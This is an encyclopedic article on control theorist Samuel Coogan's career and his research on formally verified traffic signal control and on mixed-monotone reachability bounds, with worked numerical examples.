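# Samuel Coogan: career and research in control theory and formal verification

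## Samuel Coogan's career, honours and collaborators

Samuel Coogan is a control theorist and associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta. Control theory is the mathematics of steering things that change over time, such as aircraft, power grids and road traffic. Within this field, Coogan studies how to prove, before or while an automated system runs, that it will stay safe. He first applied his work to traffic lights and freeways, and later also to drones, spacecraft and systems controlled by neural networks. In *Coogan wins CAREER grant to build mathematical foundation*, a Georgia Tech article about a grant he won in 2018, he asked how he could "provably, correctly say that the system is going to behave in a reasonable way".

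### The basic ideas

A queue of cars at a traffic light can be treated as a dynamical system, a mathematical model of how a state changes over time. The state here is the number of cars waiting. In this example, three to six cars arrive in each signal cycle, and a green light lets up to six leave. Control theorists call the arrivals a disturbance because nobody controls them. The controller is the rule that determines whether the light turns green, based on the queue.

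If a queue at a traffic light starts with ten cars, it holds between seven and ten after one green cycle, and between thirteen and sixteen after one red cycle. Each range is a reachable set, meaning all the states the system can get to from given starting states under the allowed disturbances. If the street has room for fifteen cars before the queue blocks the junction behind it, a green cycle is safe, but a red cycle could block the junction.

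More arrivals always mean a longer queue, so those ranges could be found from the smallest and largest possible numbers of arrivals, without trying every number in between. In Georgia Tech's *Coogan wins Air Force Young Investigator award*, Coogan described a similar idea for much larger networks, using "a limited number of representative points" to guarantee something about all possible outcomes.

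Real road networks have many queues that feed and block one another, and computing the exact reachable set can take a great deal of computation. Engineers then use an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set but may be larger. For example, a quick calculation for the green light might give five to twelve cars instead of seven to ten. Twelve cars still fit in the street, so the proof still works. If the calculation gave two to eighteen, the proof would fail because eighteen cars don't fit, even though the real queue never exceeds ten. An over-approximation can therefore show that a system is safe, but a failed check does not show that it is dangerous. The practical problem is to keep the set small without making the calculation slow.

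A light that is green in every cycle would hold this queue at ten cars or fewer for ever, but it would also strand drivers on the cross street. The requirement therefore needs a second part, such as that each street repeatedly gets a green light. Formal methods are techniques for proving that a system meets a precisely stated requirement of this kind, or for building one that does. Computer scientists developed them for software and hardware, and the proofs typically rely on models with finitely many states. Control theorists usually work with states that vary continuously, as Coogan, Arcak and Belta (2016) point out in *Formal Methods for Control of Traffic Flow*. Much of Coogan's research combines formal methods with control theory.

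A designer can do the checking before anyone installs the light, or a safety layer can check each decision as it comes, which is called run-time assurance. If the controller proposes red while ten cars are waiting, the layer computes the range, which includes sixteen, and substitutes green.

### Education and posts

Coogan earned his bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at Georgia Tech in 2010. In a project from May of that year, he designed a control rule that lets a formation of robots shrink to get through a narrow passage while keeping its shape. Each robot measures the position and speed of the others, works out what scale its neighbours are using, and adjusts its own until they all use the same scale, without exchanging messages. Coogan derived the rule mathematically and showed that it worked in simulation.

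He returned to the problem in 2011 with Magnus Egerstedt, a roboticist then at Georgia Tech, and Murat Arcak, a control theorist at the University of California, Berkeley. In their version, one robot sets the scale and the rest follow. They proved that the formation is stable for any connected arrangement of robots, provided the robots can exchange estimates of the scale. When the robots could only sense relative positions, their proof needed an extra geometric condition.

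By then Coogan was a graduate student at Berkeley, where he earned a master's degree in 2012 and a doctorate in 2015 under Arcak. He was a research intern at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 2012 and a postdoctoral research engineer in 2015 at Sensys Networks, which makes wireless traffic detectors. He later planned his traffic models around Sensys data, which record every passing vehicle to the millisecond.

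Coogan was an assistant professor of electrical engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) from 2015 to 2017. In the summer of 2017 he returned to Georgia Tech with a joint appointment in electrical and computer engineering and in civil and environmental engineering. The joint appointment seems to have been much of the attraction. In Georgia Tech's *New faculty member Sam Coogan connects civil and electrical engineering* (2017), he called it "especially critical" for interdisciplinary research, such as using control theory to study traffic. In Georgia Tech's *An Interview with Sam Coogan* (2020), he still put collaboration between electrical and civil engineers first among his reasons for returning, and also mentioned the opportunities in robotics.

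According to the interview, one of the problems that interested Coogan by 2020 was urban air mobility, in which small passenger aircraft fly between landing pads in a city. An aircraft can't pull over as a car can, so whoever schedules the flights has to guarantee it a free pad within reach before its fuel runs out. Coogan described his group as "more theoretically-oriented" and said that it needed some fundamental results before it could take the subject to sponsors. Between 2021 and 2023 he published such results in several papers with Qinshuang Wei and Gustav Nilsson on scheduling these flights and verifying that the schedules are safe, including when a landing site closes.

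Georgia Tech promoted Coogan to associate professor with tenure, effective August 22, 2022, according to its *Four ECE Faculty Members Awarded Promotion, Tenure*. As of August 2026, it lists him as an associate professor and as education director of its robotics degree programmes.

The civil engineering appointment has probably ended. The latest dated mention of it is in *Efficient Reachability for Safe Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 notice for a talk at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. The 2026 profile and the page Coogan maintains himself list only the School of Electrical and Computer Engineering. A Georgia Tech laboratory page still lists both schools, but it also lists him as an assistant professor, so it is out of date.

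### Awards and grants

Coogan's early honours came from his doctoral work. Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences gave him its Leon O. Chua Award in 2014, for "outstanding achievement in an area of nonlinear science". In 2016 it gave him the Eli Jury Award, which covers systems, communications, control and signal processing.

At the 2015 conference Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control (HSCC), Coogan and Arcak won the best student paper award for a fast way to build finite models of mixed monotone systems, whose dynamics split into an increasing part and a decreasing part. In December 2017 the journal *IEEE Transactions on Control of Network Systems* honoured a paper on controlling traffic lights to meet formally stated requirements. Coogan wrote it with Ebru Aydin Gol, Arcak and Calin Belta, according to Georgia Tech's *Coogan Receives IEEE Best Paper Award*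 (2017).

Coogan received two research grants in 2018, both of a kind awarded to early-career researchers on the basis of a proposal. The first was a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for a five-year project titled "Correct-By-Design Control of Traffic Flow Networks" (Georgia Tech, *Coogan Receives NSF CAREER Award*, 2018). "Correct by design" means that the method for constructing the controller also guarantees that it meets the requirement. For teaching, the plan included a contest in which undergraduates would design controllers for scale-model autonomous cars.

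One question in the project concerned roads that human drivers share with autonomous cars. Autonomous cars can follow each other very closely, and Coogan roughly estimated that a freeway could carry three times as much traffic if every car were autonomous. The effect is much harder to predict when only 10 or 20 per cent of the cars are autonomous, and he said that working it out needs a model.

The second grant came from the Young Investigator Research Program of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which funds basic research of military interest. According to the office's *AFOSR Awards Grants to 31 Scientists and Engineers*, the program received more than 290 proposals and awarded 31 grants, each worth $450,000 over three years. Coogan's project dealt with flow networks in general, such as roads, airspace, pipelines and factories, where material moves from one component to the next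 and congestion in one place can spread to others.

Some official biographies date this award to 2018 and others, including Coogan's own page, to 2019. He won it in 2018, since Georgia Tech's announcement, *Coogan Tapped for AFOSR Young Investigator Award* (2018), is dated October 1, 2018. The later year may come from the funding. Dutreix, Huh and Coogan (2022) acknowledge Air Force support under the number FA9550-19-1-0015, in which the "19" probably stands for 2019.

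Coogan has also held the Demetrius T. Paris Junior Professorship since December 1, 2018. The post is for faculty in his school who do not yet have tenure (Georgia Tech, *Coogan Named as Demetrius T. Paris Junior Professor*, 2018), but he has kept the title since gaining tenure. The professorship's funding came without the conditions of an ordinary grant, and Coogan told his interviewer that it let him think about more speculative questions such as urban air mobility.

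He also used the professorship to found the Southeast Controls Conference, which he intended to bring together the region's control theorists. He and his colleague Matthieu Bloch organised the first meeting, at Georgia Tech on November 14 and 15, 2019. They reserved the roughly 25 ordinary speaking slots for twenty-minute talks by students, and Coogan put attendance at 100. He recalled that the professorship had made the event free to attend, though Georgia Tech's *2019 Southeast Controls Conference* (2019) advertised a $25 registration fee. The 2020 meeting was cancelled because of the pandemic. Virginia Tech hosted the second meeting in November 2021, with eighty researchers from a dozen universities, and by then the organisers were planning a third at the University of Florida.

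Coogan's most prominent honour is the 2020 Donald P. Eckman Award, which the American Automatic Control Council gives each year to an outstanding young engineer in automatic control. Recipients must be under 35 on January 1 of the award year, according to Georgia Tech's *Coogan Selected for ACC Donald P. Eckman Award* (2020). The council's *Donald P. Eckman Award* cites him for contributions to "formal methods for control of autonomous systems with applications to transportation systems". Arcak won the same award in 2006.

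### Collaborators and students

Arcak was Coogan's main collaborator during his years at Berkeley. In *Publications*, Coogan lists papers with him on robot formations, the safety of systems made of many interconnected parts, the stability of traffic networks and, from 2014, traffic control from formal requirements. Belta, then at Boston University, brought expertise in formal methods for control. Aydin Gol, who had moved to Middle East Technical University by 2017, worked with Coogan, Arcak and Belta on signalised intersections.

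At the same time, Coogan did more applied work with the Berkeley engineer Pravin Varaiya. They used detailed sensor data to predict traffic, and with several colleagues they worked on offsets, the delays between green lights at neighbouring junctions. A case study on offsets won a best student paper award in 2018.

At Georgia Tech, Coogan's research broadened. With Daniel Lazar and Ramtin Pedarsani, he studied traffic that mixes human-driven and autonomous cars, including how to route the cars and what tolls to charge. By November 2018 his group had nine graduate students.

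Maxence Dutreix was one of Coogan's doctoral students and finished in May 2020. *Verification and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dutreix, 2020) deals with how likely a system with random disturbances is to meet its requirement. His method divides the continuous range of states into finitely many cells. The chance of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the first cell the system is, so the model uses a range of probabilities for each move. The method then gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the system meets its requirement.

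Matthew Abate, also a student at the time, worked with Coogan on safety under disturbances that have no assigned probabilities. In *Computing Robustly Forward Invariant Sets for Mixed-Monotone Systems*, Abate and Coogan (2020) looked for regions that a system never leaves once inside, whatever the disturbance. A small example is ten cars or fewer under a permanent green light. Abate and Coogan also wrote a series of papers on run-time assurance with Eric Feron, a specialist in aerospace control. With two other researchers, the three wrote a long introduction to the subject, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022). Coogan's FACTS Lab also advertised a postdoctoral position that he and Feron could share.

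Mohit Srinivasan's papers with Coogan concern mobile robots and barrier functions. A barrier function assigns each state a number that is zero or higher when the state is safe, and the controller may choose only actions that keep it there. Complicated tasks need several such functions at once. In a summary reprinted in ExpertFile's directory of academics, Srinivasan and Coogan note that earlier methods can then fail because no single action satisfies all the conditions. They proposed a way to combine the functions and rank them by priority, proved that the robot completes its task under the resulting controller, and tested it in simulation and on real robots.

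Coogan began publishing on neural networks in 2022, mostly with Saber Jafarpour. The two worked with Abate, Alexander Davydov and Francesco Bullo on how much a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. From 2023, Coogan, Jafarpour and Akash Harapanahalli studied systems controlled by a neural network and wrote software to compute bounds on the systems' behaviour.

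## Controlling traffic signals with formal methods

Coogan's 2015 doctoral dissertation, *Synthesis and Verification of Networked Systems with Applications to Transportation Networks*, combines the automatic design of controllers from precisely stated requirements with mathematical analysis of how traffic flow settles over time. *Traffic Network Control From Temporal Logic Specifications* (Coogan, Aydin Gol and colleagues, 2015), the award-winning paper on traffic lights, is part of the design work and covers every step from requirement to working controller.

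### Writing traffic requirements in logic

Engineers who coordinate traffic lights usually aim to get as many cars through as possible, or to stop queues from growing without limit. Coogan and colleagues expressed more detailed requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for requirements over time. An LTL formula joins statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "link 1 holds at most 30 vehicles", where a link is a stretch of road leading to a junction. It joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and with terms for time such as "always", "eventually" and "next".

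The order of the symbols ◇ ("eventually") and □ ("always") changes what a formula requires. Let x be the number of vehicles on a link of the corridor, or main road. Requiring ◇□(x ≤ 30) for each link allows congestion at first, but after some moment no corridor link may ever exceed 30 vehicles again. Swapping the symbols gives the much weaker □◇(x ≤ 30), which requires only that x be at most 30 "infinitely often". The queue could then pass 30 every afternoon as long as it always came back down. The weaker form suits a cross street, which needs a green light repeatedly but not all the time.

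LTL can also link one event to another. A designer can require that a long queue is always eventually followed by a short one, or that a green light at one junction is always followed by a green at the next junction one time step later.

The operator "eventually" sets no deadline, but a designer can impose one by repeating "next" once for each time step allowed. In a 2017 tutorial in *IEEE Control Systems Magazine*, Coogan and colleagues warn that this often makes the later computation much larger. They point to signal temporal logic, a related language with built-in time limits, as an alternative.

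### The queue model

In the traffic-light paper's model, the state is the number of vehicles queued on each link, and time moves in short steps. The model treats traffic as a fluid, so a queue can contain a fractional number of vehicles, such as 12.4.

When a link has a green light, the number of vehicles that leave in one step is the smallest of three numbers:

- the queue itself
- the saturation flow, which is the most that can cross the stop line in one step
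- the number that the roads downstream have space to take.

The next queue length is the current length, minus the vehicles that leave, plus those that arrive from upstream links and from outside the network. No vehicles leave while the light is red. The designer has to state limits on the outside arrivals in advance.

In a hypothetical example, 25 cars are waiting at a green light, the saturation flow is 20, and half the drivers want to turn into a side street with room for eight more cars. Only 16 cars can leave, eight into the side street and eight elsewhere, even if the other roads are empty. The next driver who wants the side street has to wait and holds up everyone behind. Traffic researchers have observed this kind of blocking even on wide freeways.

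### Bounding the next queue

Blocking complicates the network, but each queue still affects the others in a consistent direction. A link's queue at the next time step rises with its current queue and with the queues upstream, because longer queues there have more cars to send. It also rises with the queues downstream, because a full road ahead stops cars from leaving. It falls with the queues on adjacent links, which start at the same junction, because cars waiting to enter a full adjacent link block cars bound for this one.

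Coogan and colleagues call this property componentwise monotonicity. As any given queue grows, another link's queue at the next time step either never falls or never rises. Their proof requires time steps short enough that a link too full to accept all its incoming traffic can't empty within one step.

The benefit is that two calculations are enough to bound each queue. As an invented example, suppose that

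next queue = 10 + 0.5a + 0.2b − 0.3c

where a is the queue upstream, between 10 and 20, b is the queue downstream, between 0 and 10, and c is the queue on an adjacent link, between 5 and 15. The smallest result comes from the lowest a, the lowest b and the highest c, and is 10 + 5 + 0 − 4.5 = 10.5. The largest comes from the highest a, the highest b and the lowest c, and is 10 + 10 + 2 − 1.5 = 20.5. The three ranges form a box with eight corners, and the calculation used two of them. With ten queues in the formula there would be 1,024 corners, and two would still be enough.

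Doing this for every link gives a box that contains the reachable set after one step. The range for each link is exact, but the box can still be larger than the reachable set. In a three-road example from the tutorial, road 1 feeds roads 2 and 3. The method puts the next queue between 20 and 43 vehicles on road 2 and between 10 and 25 on road 3. But road 2 can only drop to 20 if road 3 is nearly full and blocks the junction, and then road 3 still has at least 20 vehicles after the step. The box therefore includes the impossible combination of 20 vehicles on road 2 and 10 on road 3.

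Componentwise monotonicity is a simple case of mixed monotonicity, which Coogan went on to use for many systems other than traffic.

### From boxes to a controller

LTL design tools need finitely many states, so Coogan and colleagues divide the possible combinations of queue lengths into boxes. One box might contain every case with 10 to 20 vehicles on link 1, up to 15 on link 2, and so on. Each box becomes one state in a finite abstraction, a model that includes every behaviour of the original and possibly some extra ones.

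For each box and each setting of the traffic lights, a computer calculates bounds on the next queues and draws an arrow to every box that overlaps those bounds. Every move the traffic can make then has an arrow, but some arrows match no possible move because the bounds are too loose. Even when every arrow is correct, a sequence of arrows can be impossible. For example, traffic may be able to go from box A to box B, and from B to C, but never from A through B to C, because traffic from A always arrives in a part of B from which it can't reach C.

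Separate software turns the LTL requirement into a Rabin automaton, a small machine that updates its mode at each step, based on what is true, to track progress toward the requirement. The tutorial's example is the requirement "whenever a happens, b happens then or later", which needs two modes, "nothing outstanding" and "waiting for b". Traffic meets this requirement if the automaton is in the "nothing outstanding" mode infinitely often. Other requirements need more modes, including some that the automaton may enter only finitely many times.

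The next step is to combine the abstraction and the automaton into one large model, the product automaton. The software treats it as a game in which the controller picks the light setting and an opponent picks which possible arrow the traffic follows. The opponent represents the unknown arrivals and any detail the boxes leave out. A strategy that wins against every choice by the opponent also works for the original queue model, because the arrows include every move that model can make.

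The winning strategy is a set of lookup tables, one for each mode of the automaton. At each time step, the controller finds which box the queues are in and looks up the light setting. The controller doesn't need exact queue lengths, and nearly all the computing is done in advance.

### A simulated corridor

Coogan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated network of four signalised intersections, with four links on the main road and six on cross streets. Each intersection could give a green light to either the main road or its cross street, so the network had 16 possible signal settings. In each 15-second time step, up to ten vehicles could arrive at the start of the main road and on each of four cross-street links. These four links could change from step to step.

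The requirement had three parts:

- Every cross street gets a green light infinitely often.
- Eventually each corridor link holds at most 30 vehicles, and this stays true.
- At the fourth intersection, each setting lasts at least two steps, which gives pedestrians time to cross.

The limit is 30 vehicles because the last three corridor links hold 50 each and at most 20 can cross a stop line in one step. A link with 30 or fewer therefore always has room for the next group.

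The researchers divided the possible queues into 408 boxes. The model also had to record the last signal setting to cover requirements about the lights themselves, bringing the total to 408 × 16 = 6,528 states. On a MacBook Pro, the abstraction took 22.4 seconds, the product automaton 30.9 minutes and the strategy 15.5 minutes. The bounding step, a serious bottleneck in earlier methods, was by far the quickest part.

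The resulting controller meets the requirement whatever the initial queues. For comparison, the researchers simulated a fixed-time plan that switched between the main road and the cross streets every three steps (a figure caption gives four). This plan violated the congestion requirement, and the last three corridor links repeatedly filled to capacity.

This comparison is weak evidence of how the controller would perform against a good existing system, because the fixed plan ignores the queues and the paper shows only one run of each controller with random arrivals. The guarantee doesn't depend on those runs, since it covers every pattern of arrivals within the stated limits. But it applies only to the model, which assumes, for instance, that a constant share of drivers turns at each junction. The model also leaves out cars that arrive when an entry road is full. The requirement sets no limit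 on cross-street queues or on the time between green lights, so a controller could satisfy it and still leave some drivers waiting a long time.

### Larger networks

The main obstacle to using the method in a city is the number of boxes. If each link's queue has its own fixed set of ranges, the boxes form a regular grid, and their number grows exponentially with the number of links. A second case study, in the tutorial, had only five links, with six ranges for three of them and four for the other two, yet it had 6³ × 4² = 3,456 boxes. With eight light settings, the model had 27,648 states. Computing the abstraction took 35 seconds, and solving the game took 43 minutes. A grid with four ranges on each of ten links would have more than a million boxes. The corridor needed only 408 because the researchers used larger boxes where there was little traffic.

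The search can also fail to find a good controller when one exists. The opponent may win by using the extra arrows, which represent moves that the traffic can't make. Smaller boxes remove some of these moves but add states. Coogan and colleagues accept this kind of error as unavoidable with abstractions in general.

They suggested breaking one enormous problem into several small ones by dividing a large network into neighbourhoods joined by a few roads. Each neighbourhood gets its own controller, designed on the assumption that the neighbours will meet certain conditions, such as sending no more than a given number of cars. In return, the controller provides a guarantee to those neighbours.

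Arcak, Belta and others pursued this idea in a project funded by the National Science Foundation. *Efficient Traffic Management*, a poster on the project by Arcak, Belta and Horowitz, describes agreements between neighbourhoods that change with current traffic. These reduced total delays compared with fixed agreements, which always have to allow for the worst case. The poster also describes a way of building abstractions that can handle models with 10⁵¹ states, using the fact that distant roads don't affect each other directly. This is a large advance for the abstraction step, but a designer still has to find a controller for the resulting model.

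The team also planned to make its testing more realistic by using detailed simulations based on traffic data from Interstate 210 in Southern California, according to *Efficient Traffic Management*, CPS-VO's summary of the project.

In the tutorial, Coogan and colleagues describe practical obstacles to using these methods. Older signal systems often need expensive new hardware before they can run a new strategy, and one agency may control the freeway ramps while another controls the lights on nearby streets. Sensors are less of a problem, since wireless detectors in the road can already estimate queues. The model also treats all vehicles alike, although trucks take up more space, and it can't be used to show that individual cars will avoid collisions.

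### How traffic settles

The other half of the dissertation concerns how traffic behaves when cars arrive at a steady rate. Coogan and Arcak (2014), in *A Compartmental Model for Traffic Networks and its Dynamical Behavior*, treat each road as a compartment, with traffic flowing from one to the next. The more traffic a road contains, the more is ready to leave it and the less it can accept. If a road after a junction can't accept all the traffic heading for it, the flow from every road into the junction falls by the same proportion. The network has no loops, which is a reasonable simplification for, say, the roads leading out of a city in the evening.

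Because fixed shares of drivers take each turn, the arrivals determine how much traffic every road would carry in a steady state. If the on-ramps can deliver these flows and every road has enough capacity for them, the network has an equilibrium, in which as much traffic leaves each road as enters it. The equilibrium flows are unique. If every road has spare capacity, the amount of traffic on each road is also unique, and the network returns to this equilibrium after a small disturbance. A network that starts empty also converges to an equilibrium in which traffic moves freely.

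During rush hour, more cars may arrive than the roads can carry. Queues on some on-ramps then grow without limit, but Coogan and Arcak proved that steady flows on the roads still exist. These flows are unique if only one route connects any two junctions, ignoring the direction of travel, but may not be if there are several routes.

The paper's strongest convergence result is for networks where roads merge but never split, such as a freeway with on-ramps. If all the roads entering a junction lose the same share of their traffic to exits, the flows settle from any starting point. Splits make the analysis harder because more traffic on one road can then reduce the flow into another through blocking. In the dissertation, Coogan proved convergence from any starting point by using mixed monotonicity to embed the traffic network in a larger system.

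Blocking is also why ramp metering works. Ramp metering uses a signal to limit how fast cars enter a freeway. In one of the paper's examples, traffic from ramp A splits evenly between two roads, one of which merges with ramp B into a stretch that can carry 3,000 vehicles an hour. Each ramp receives 2,500 vehicles an hour and, without metering, lets in 2,000. The road before the merge backs up and blocks ramp A, even for drivers headed to the uncongested road.

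Limiting ramp B to 1,750 vehicles an hour clears the blockage. Ramp A can then let in all 2,500 of its vehicles an hour, and the total rises from 4,000 to 4,250. However, the queue at ramp B now grows by 750 vehicles an hour instead of 500, while the queue at ramp A stops growing. Coogan and Arcak named more equal ramp queues as a possible goal for later work. They also showed how to find the best constant limits for any network of this kind with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

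### Later transport research

At Georgia Tech, Coogan extended his transport research to systems in which companies set prices or schedules. In *Mixed Autonomy in Ride-Sharing Networks*, Wei, Pedarsani and Coogan (2019) studied how a ride-sharing company would combine human drivers with self-driving cars. They compared three rules for assigning passengers: human drivers first, self-driving cars first, or in proportion to the number of each available. All three rules gave the same maximum profit, although the researchers had expected the choice to matter. At the most profitable equilibrium every vehicle has a passenger, so the company doesn't have to choose which vehicles go empty. Depending on what a self-driving car costs to run, the company does best with only human drivers, only self-driving cars, or in some cases a mixture. The result assumes steady demand, so it doesn't cover a sudden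 rush, such as after a concert.

An electric-vehicle charging station has limited parking spaces and power, and its prices affect how fast drivers choose to charge and therefore how long they stay. In *Resource Aware Pricing for Electric Vehicle Charging*, Santoyo, Nilsson and Coogan (2020) calculated upper bounds on the number of parked vehicles and their total power use, which a station can use to choose its prices. Unlike the traffic-light guarantee, these bounds have a small chance of being exceeded.

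Coogan's work on urban air mobility returned to strict guarantees. *Capacity-Constrained Urban Air Mobility Scheduling* (Wei, Nilsson and Coogan, 2021) studies flights whose duration is uncertain but bounded. Its scheduler reserves a landing pad from the earliest time an aircraft could arrive until the latest time it could leave. In one example, a flight takes between one and four units of time and the aircraft then spends one unit on the ground, so the pad is reserved from time 1 to time 5 and a second flight can't be scheduled in time to meet its deadline. If the first aircraft lands at time 2, the uncertainty is gone, and the second can safely take off at time 3. In two simulated networks, the method found workable, though not necessarily optimal, schedules for 200 trips in under a second.

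Bad weather may also close a landing site while aircraft are on their way to it. In *Safe Schedule Verification for Urban Air Mobility Networks with Node Closures*, Wei, Nilsson and Coogan (2022) worked out exactly when a schedule leaves every aircraft a backup site with enough room. They turned these conditions into a check and demonstrated it on a network with up to 1,000 aircraft. The check's computing effort grows with the square of the number of aircraft, far slower than the exponential growth of a grid of boxes.

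## Bounding a system's behaviour with mixed monotonicity

Two calculations are enough to bound a queue at a traffic light because each queue affects each of the others in one consistent direction. Mixed monotonicity also covers the many systems where the direction depends on the circumstances, including systems that change continuously instead of in steps.

### Monotone and mixed monotone systems

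A system is monotone if its trajectories keep their order. If every variable in one trajectory starts at least as high as in another, and every disturbance is always at least as high, then every variable stays at least as high. This makes a monotone system easy to bound, because the trajectory with the lowest starting values and disturbances and the one with the highest enclose all the others.

Control theorists write a continuous system as x′ = f(x, w), where x is the state, w is the disturbance and x′ is the state's rate of change. The system is monotone if raising a state variable or a disturbance never lowers the rate of change of any other state variable.

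A mixed monotone system only has to split into an increasing part and a decreasing part. The decomposition function d(x, w, y, v) does this by taking two copies of the state, x and y, and two of the disturbance, w and v. It has to meet three conditions:

- When the copies agree, it gives the true dynamics, so d(x, w, x, w) = f(x, w).
- Raising w, or any variable in x, never lowers the rate that d gives for another variable.
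- Raising v, or any variable in y, never raises the rate that d gives for any variable.

Every monotone system is mixed monotone, with a function d that does not depend on y or v. The traffic queues are also mixed monotone, because d can take the variables that lengthen a queue from x and those that shorten it from y.

This way of splitting a system is older than Coogan's work. In 2006, Germán Enciso, Hal Smith and Eduardo Sontag used it to prove that certain systems settle to an equilibrium. Coogan calls their paper foundational in his tutorial *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems*. In *Efficient Finite Abstraction of Mixed Monotone Systems* (2015), Coogan and Arcak added disturbances to the definition for systems that move in steps, and put it to a new use, building finite abstractions. As with the queues, two evaluations of d are enough to bound the next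 state from any box.

One of their test cases was a population of flour beetles, which eat their own eggs. If there are no larvae now, the number of larvae in two weeks will be 7.88n·e^(−0.011n), where n is the number of adults. It rises until there are about 91 adults, then falls as cannibalism outweighs the extra eggs. The decomposition function, 7.88x·e^(−0.011y), separates the two roles of the adults. It rises with the x adults that lay eggs and falls with the y adults that eat them.

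For a population of 50 to 100 adults, the lower bound assumes that 50 adults lay eggs (x = 50) and 100 eat them (y = 100), which gives 131 larvae. The upper bound uses x = 100 and y = 50, which gives 455. The true range is 227 to 264. The bounds are valid but loose because they let x and y differ, although the same adults lay and eat the eggs.

Coogan and Arcak divided the possible populations into 2,376 boxes and computed the abstraction in under a second. Some boxes had an arrow back to themselves, which suggested that the population could stay there forever. To test such an arrow, they bounded the next step, kept only the part still inside the box, and repeated this. If nothing was left, the arrow was false. They removed 14 such arrows. A standard checking program then took 103 seconds to prove a statement about the beetles' boom and bust: whenever there are at most 10 larvae and at least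 40 adults, the larvae later number at least 150.

### How one trajectory bounds all the others

A continuous system has no next step to bound, so the box itself has to move. Let L be the box's lower corner and U its upper corner, and let a and b be the lowest and highest possible disturbances. The corners follow the embedding system:

- L′ = d(L, a, U, b)
- U′ = d(U, b, L, a)

This system has twice as many variables as the original but no unknown disturbance, so simulating it once gives the box at every moment.

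No real trajectory can leave the box. Suppose one is about to cross the lower limit for some variable. At that moment the variable equals its lower limit, and the other variables and the disturbances are within their ranges. The lower limit moves at the rate d(L, a, U, b). Replacing L and a with the actual state and disturbance can't reduce this rate, because the actual values are at least as high and d doesn't fall as these inputs rise. Replacing U and b can't reduce it either, because the actual values are no higher and d falls as these inputs rise. After both replacements, d equals the variable's true rate of change, so the variable rises at least as fast as its lower limit and can't cross it. The same argument works for the upper limits.

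The second condition exempts a variable's effect on itself because the variable and its limit are equal at the moment of crossing, so that effect is the same for both.

### A tight bound and a useless one

For linear systems, Coogan gives a simple rule for building d. When one variable influences another, d takes the influencing variable's value from the first copy if the influence is positive and from the second if it is negative. For a variable's effect on itself, d always uses the first copy.

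Take the system x₁′ = −x₁ − x₂ + w and x₂′ = −x₂, with x₁ starting between 1 and 2, x₂ between 0 and 1, and w always between 0 and 1. Only the influence of x₂ on x₁ is negative, so the corners follow these equations:

- L₁′ = −L₁ − U₂
- L₂′ = −L₂
- U₁′ = −U₁ − L₂ + 1
- U₂′ = −U₂

Since L₂ starts at 0, it stays there, and U₂ shrinks as e^(−t). Solving the other two equations puts x₁ between (1 − t)e^(−t) and 1 + e^(−t). At t = 1, the box runs from 0 to 1.37 for x₁ and from 0 to 0.37 for x₂. No smaller box would contain every possible state at that time, because real trajectories reach its limits. The lowest x₁ comes from starting at (1, 1) with no disturbance, and the highest from starting at (2, 0) with w = 1 throughout.

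The system x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ moves every point around a circle at constant speed. A square of side 0.2 rotates, so it never spans more than its diagonal, about 0.28, on either axis. In the embedding system, the box's width grows at a rate equal to its height, and its height at a rate equal to its width, so both equal 0.2e^t. At t = 3 the box is about 4.0 across. After one full turn, at t ≈ 6.3, the square is back where it started, but the box is about 107 across.

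The excess builds up because a box can't represent how the variables are related. As the square turns, the box has to widen to contain its corners. The method then treats every point in the wider box as a possible state, and the next box has to contain all of those points. This doesn't happen in the first example, because x₂ affects x₁ but not the reverse.

### Every system has a decomposition function

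*Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* (Abate, Dutreix and Coogan, 2020) proved that every system x′ = f(x, w) is mixed monotone if f is Lipschitz continuous, meaning there is a limit to how sharply f varies. Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay had already proved a similar result for systems that change in discrete time steps.

The proof constructs the decomposition function. The box's lower limit for a variable moves at the lowest rate that f gives for that variable when it is held at the limit and everything else ranges over the box. The upper limit moves at the highest rate that f gives when the variable is held at the upper limit instead. Abate and colleagues call this function tight because no other decomposition function gives smaller boxes.

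The theorem doesn't guarantee that every bound is useful. For the rotation, the box grows exponentially even with the tight decomposition function. The tight function can also be hard to compute, because finding the lowest and highest rates means solving an optimisation problem for each variable at every instant. A formula can sometimes replace the optimisation, but the number of cases in it can grow exponentially with the number of variables. That would remove the method's main advantage, so a looser function is sometimes the better choice.

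### Reducing the excess

The choice of function can greatly affect how tight the bounds are. Abate and Coogan studied the system x₁′ = x₂² + 2 and x₂′ = x₁, with both variables starting between −0.5 and 0.5. At the start, the true rate of change of x₁ is between 2 and 2.25, and the tight function gives exactly these limits. A general recipe, which uses only bounds on how strongly the variables affect each other, gives −7.75 to 12.25. This range is so wide partly because the recipe was applied to a larger region, with both variables between −5 and 5. A third function, which Abate and Coogan built by hand from polynomials, gives 1.75 to 2.25.

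*Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* (Abate and Coogan, 2020) shows how to combine two imperfect functions. At each instant, the lower limits follow whichever function gives the higher rate, and the upper limits follow whichever gives the lower rate. The resulting box is never larger than the overlap of the boxes that the two functions give separately.

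They also changed the coordinates, because a box in slanted coordinates is a parallelogram in the original ones and may fit the reachable set better. In one example, x₁′ = x₁ − x₂ + x₂³ + w and x₂′ = x₁ − x₂. This system isn't monotone, but with p = x₁ − x₂ and q = x₂ it becomes p′ = q³ + w and q′ = p, which is monotone. The method then gives the smallest parallelogram with sides in those directions.

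Several coordinate systems together give a tighter bound than one, because the reachable set must lie in the overlap of all the parallelograms. In another two-variable example, Abate and Coogan used ten coordinate systems. The overlap had an area of 1.71, much smaller than a single parallelogram but still about two and a half times the true reachable set's area of 0.67. The technique doesn't help with the rotation, because in any fixed linear coordinates the box still grows at least as fast as e^t in the long run.

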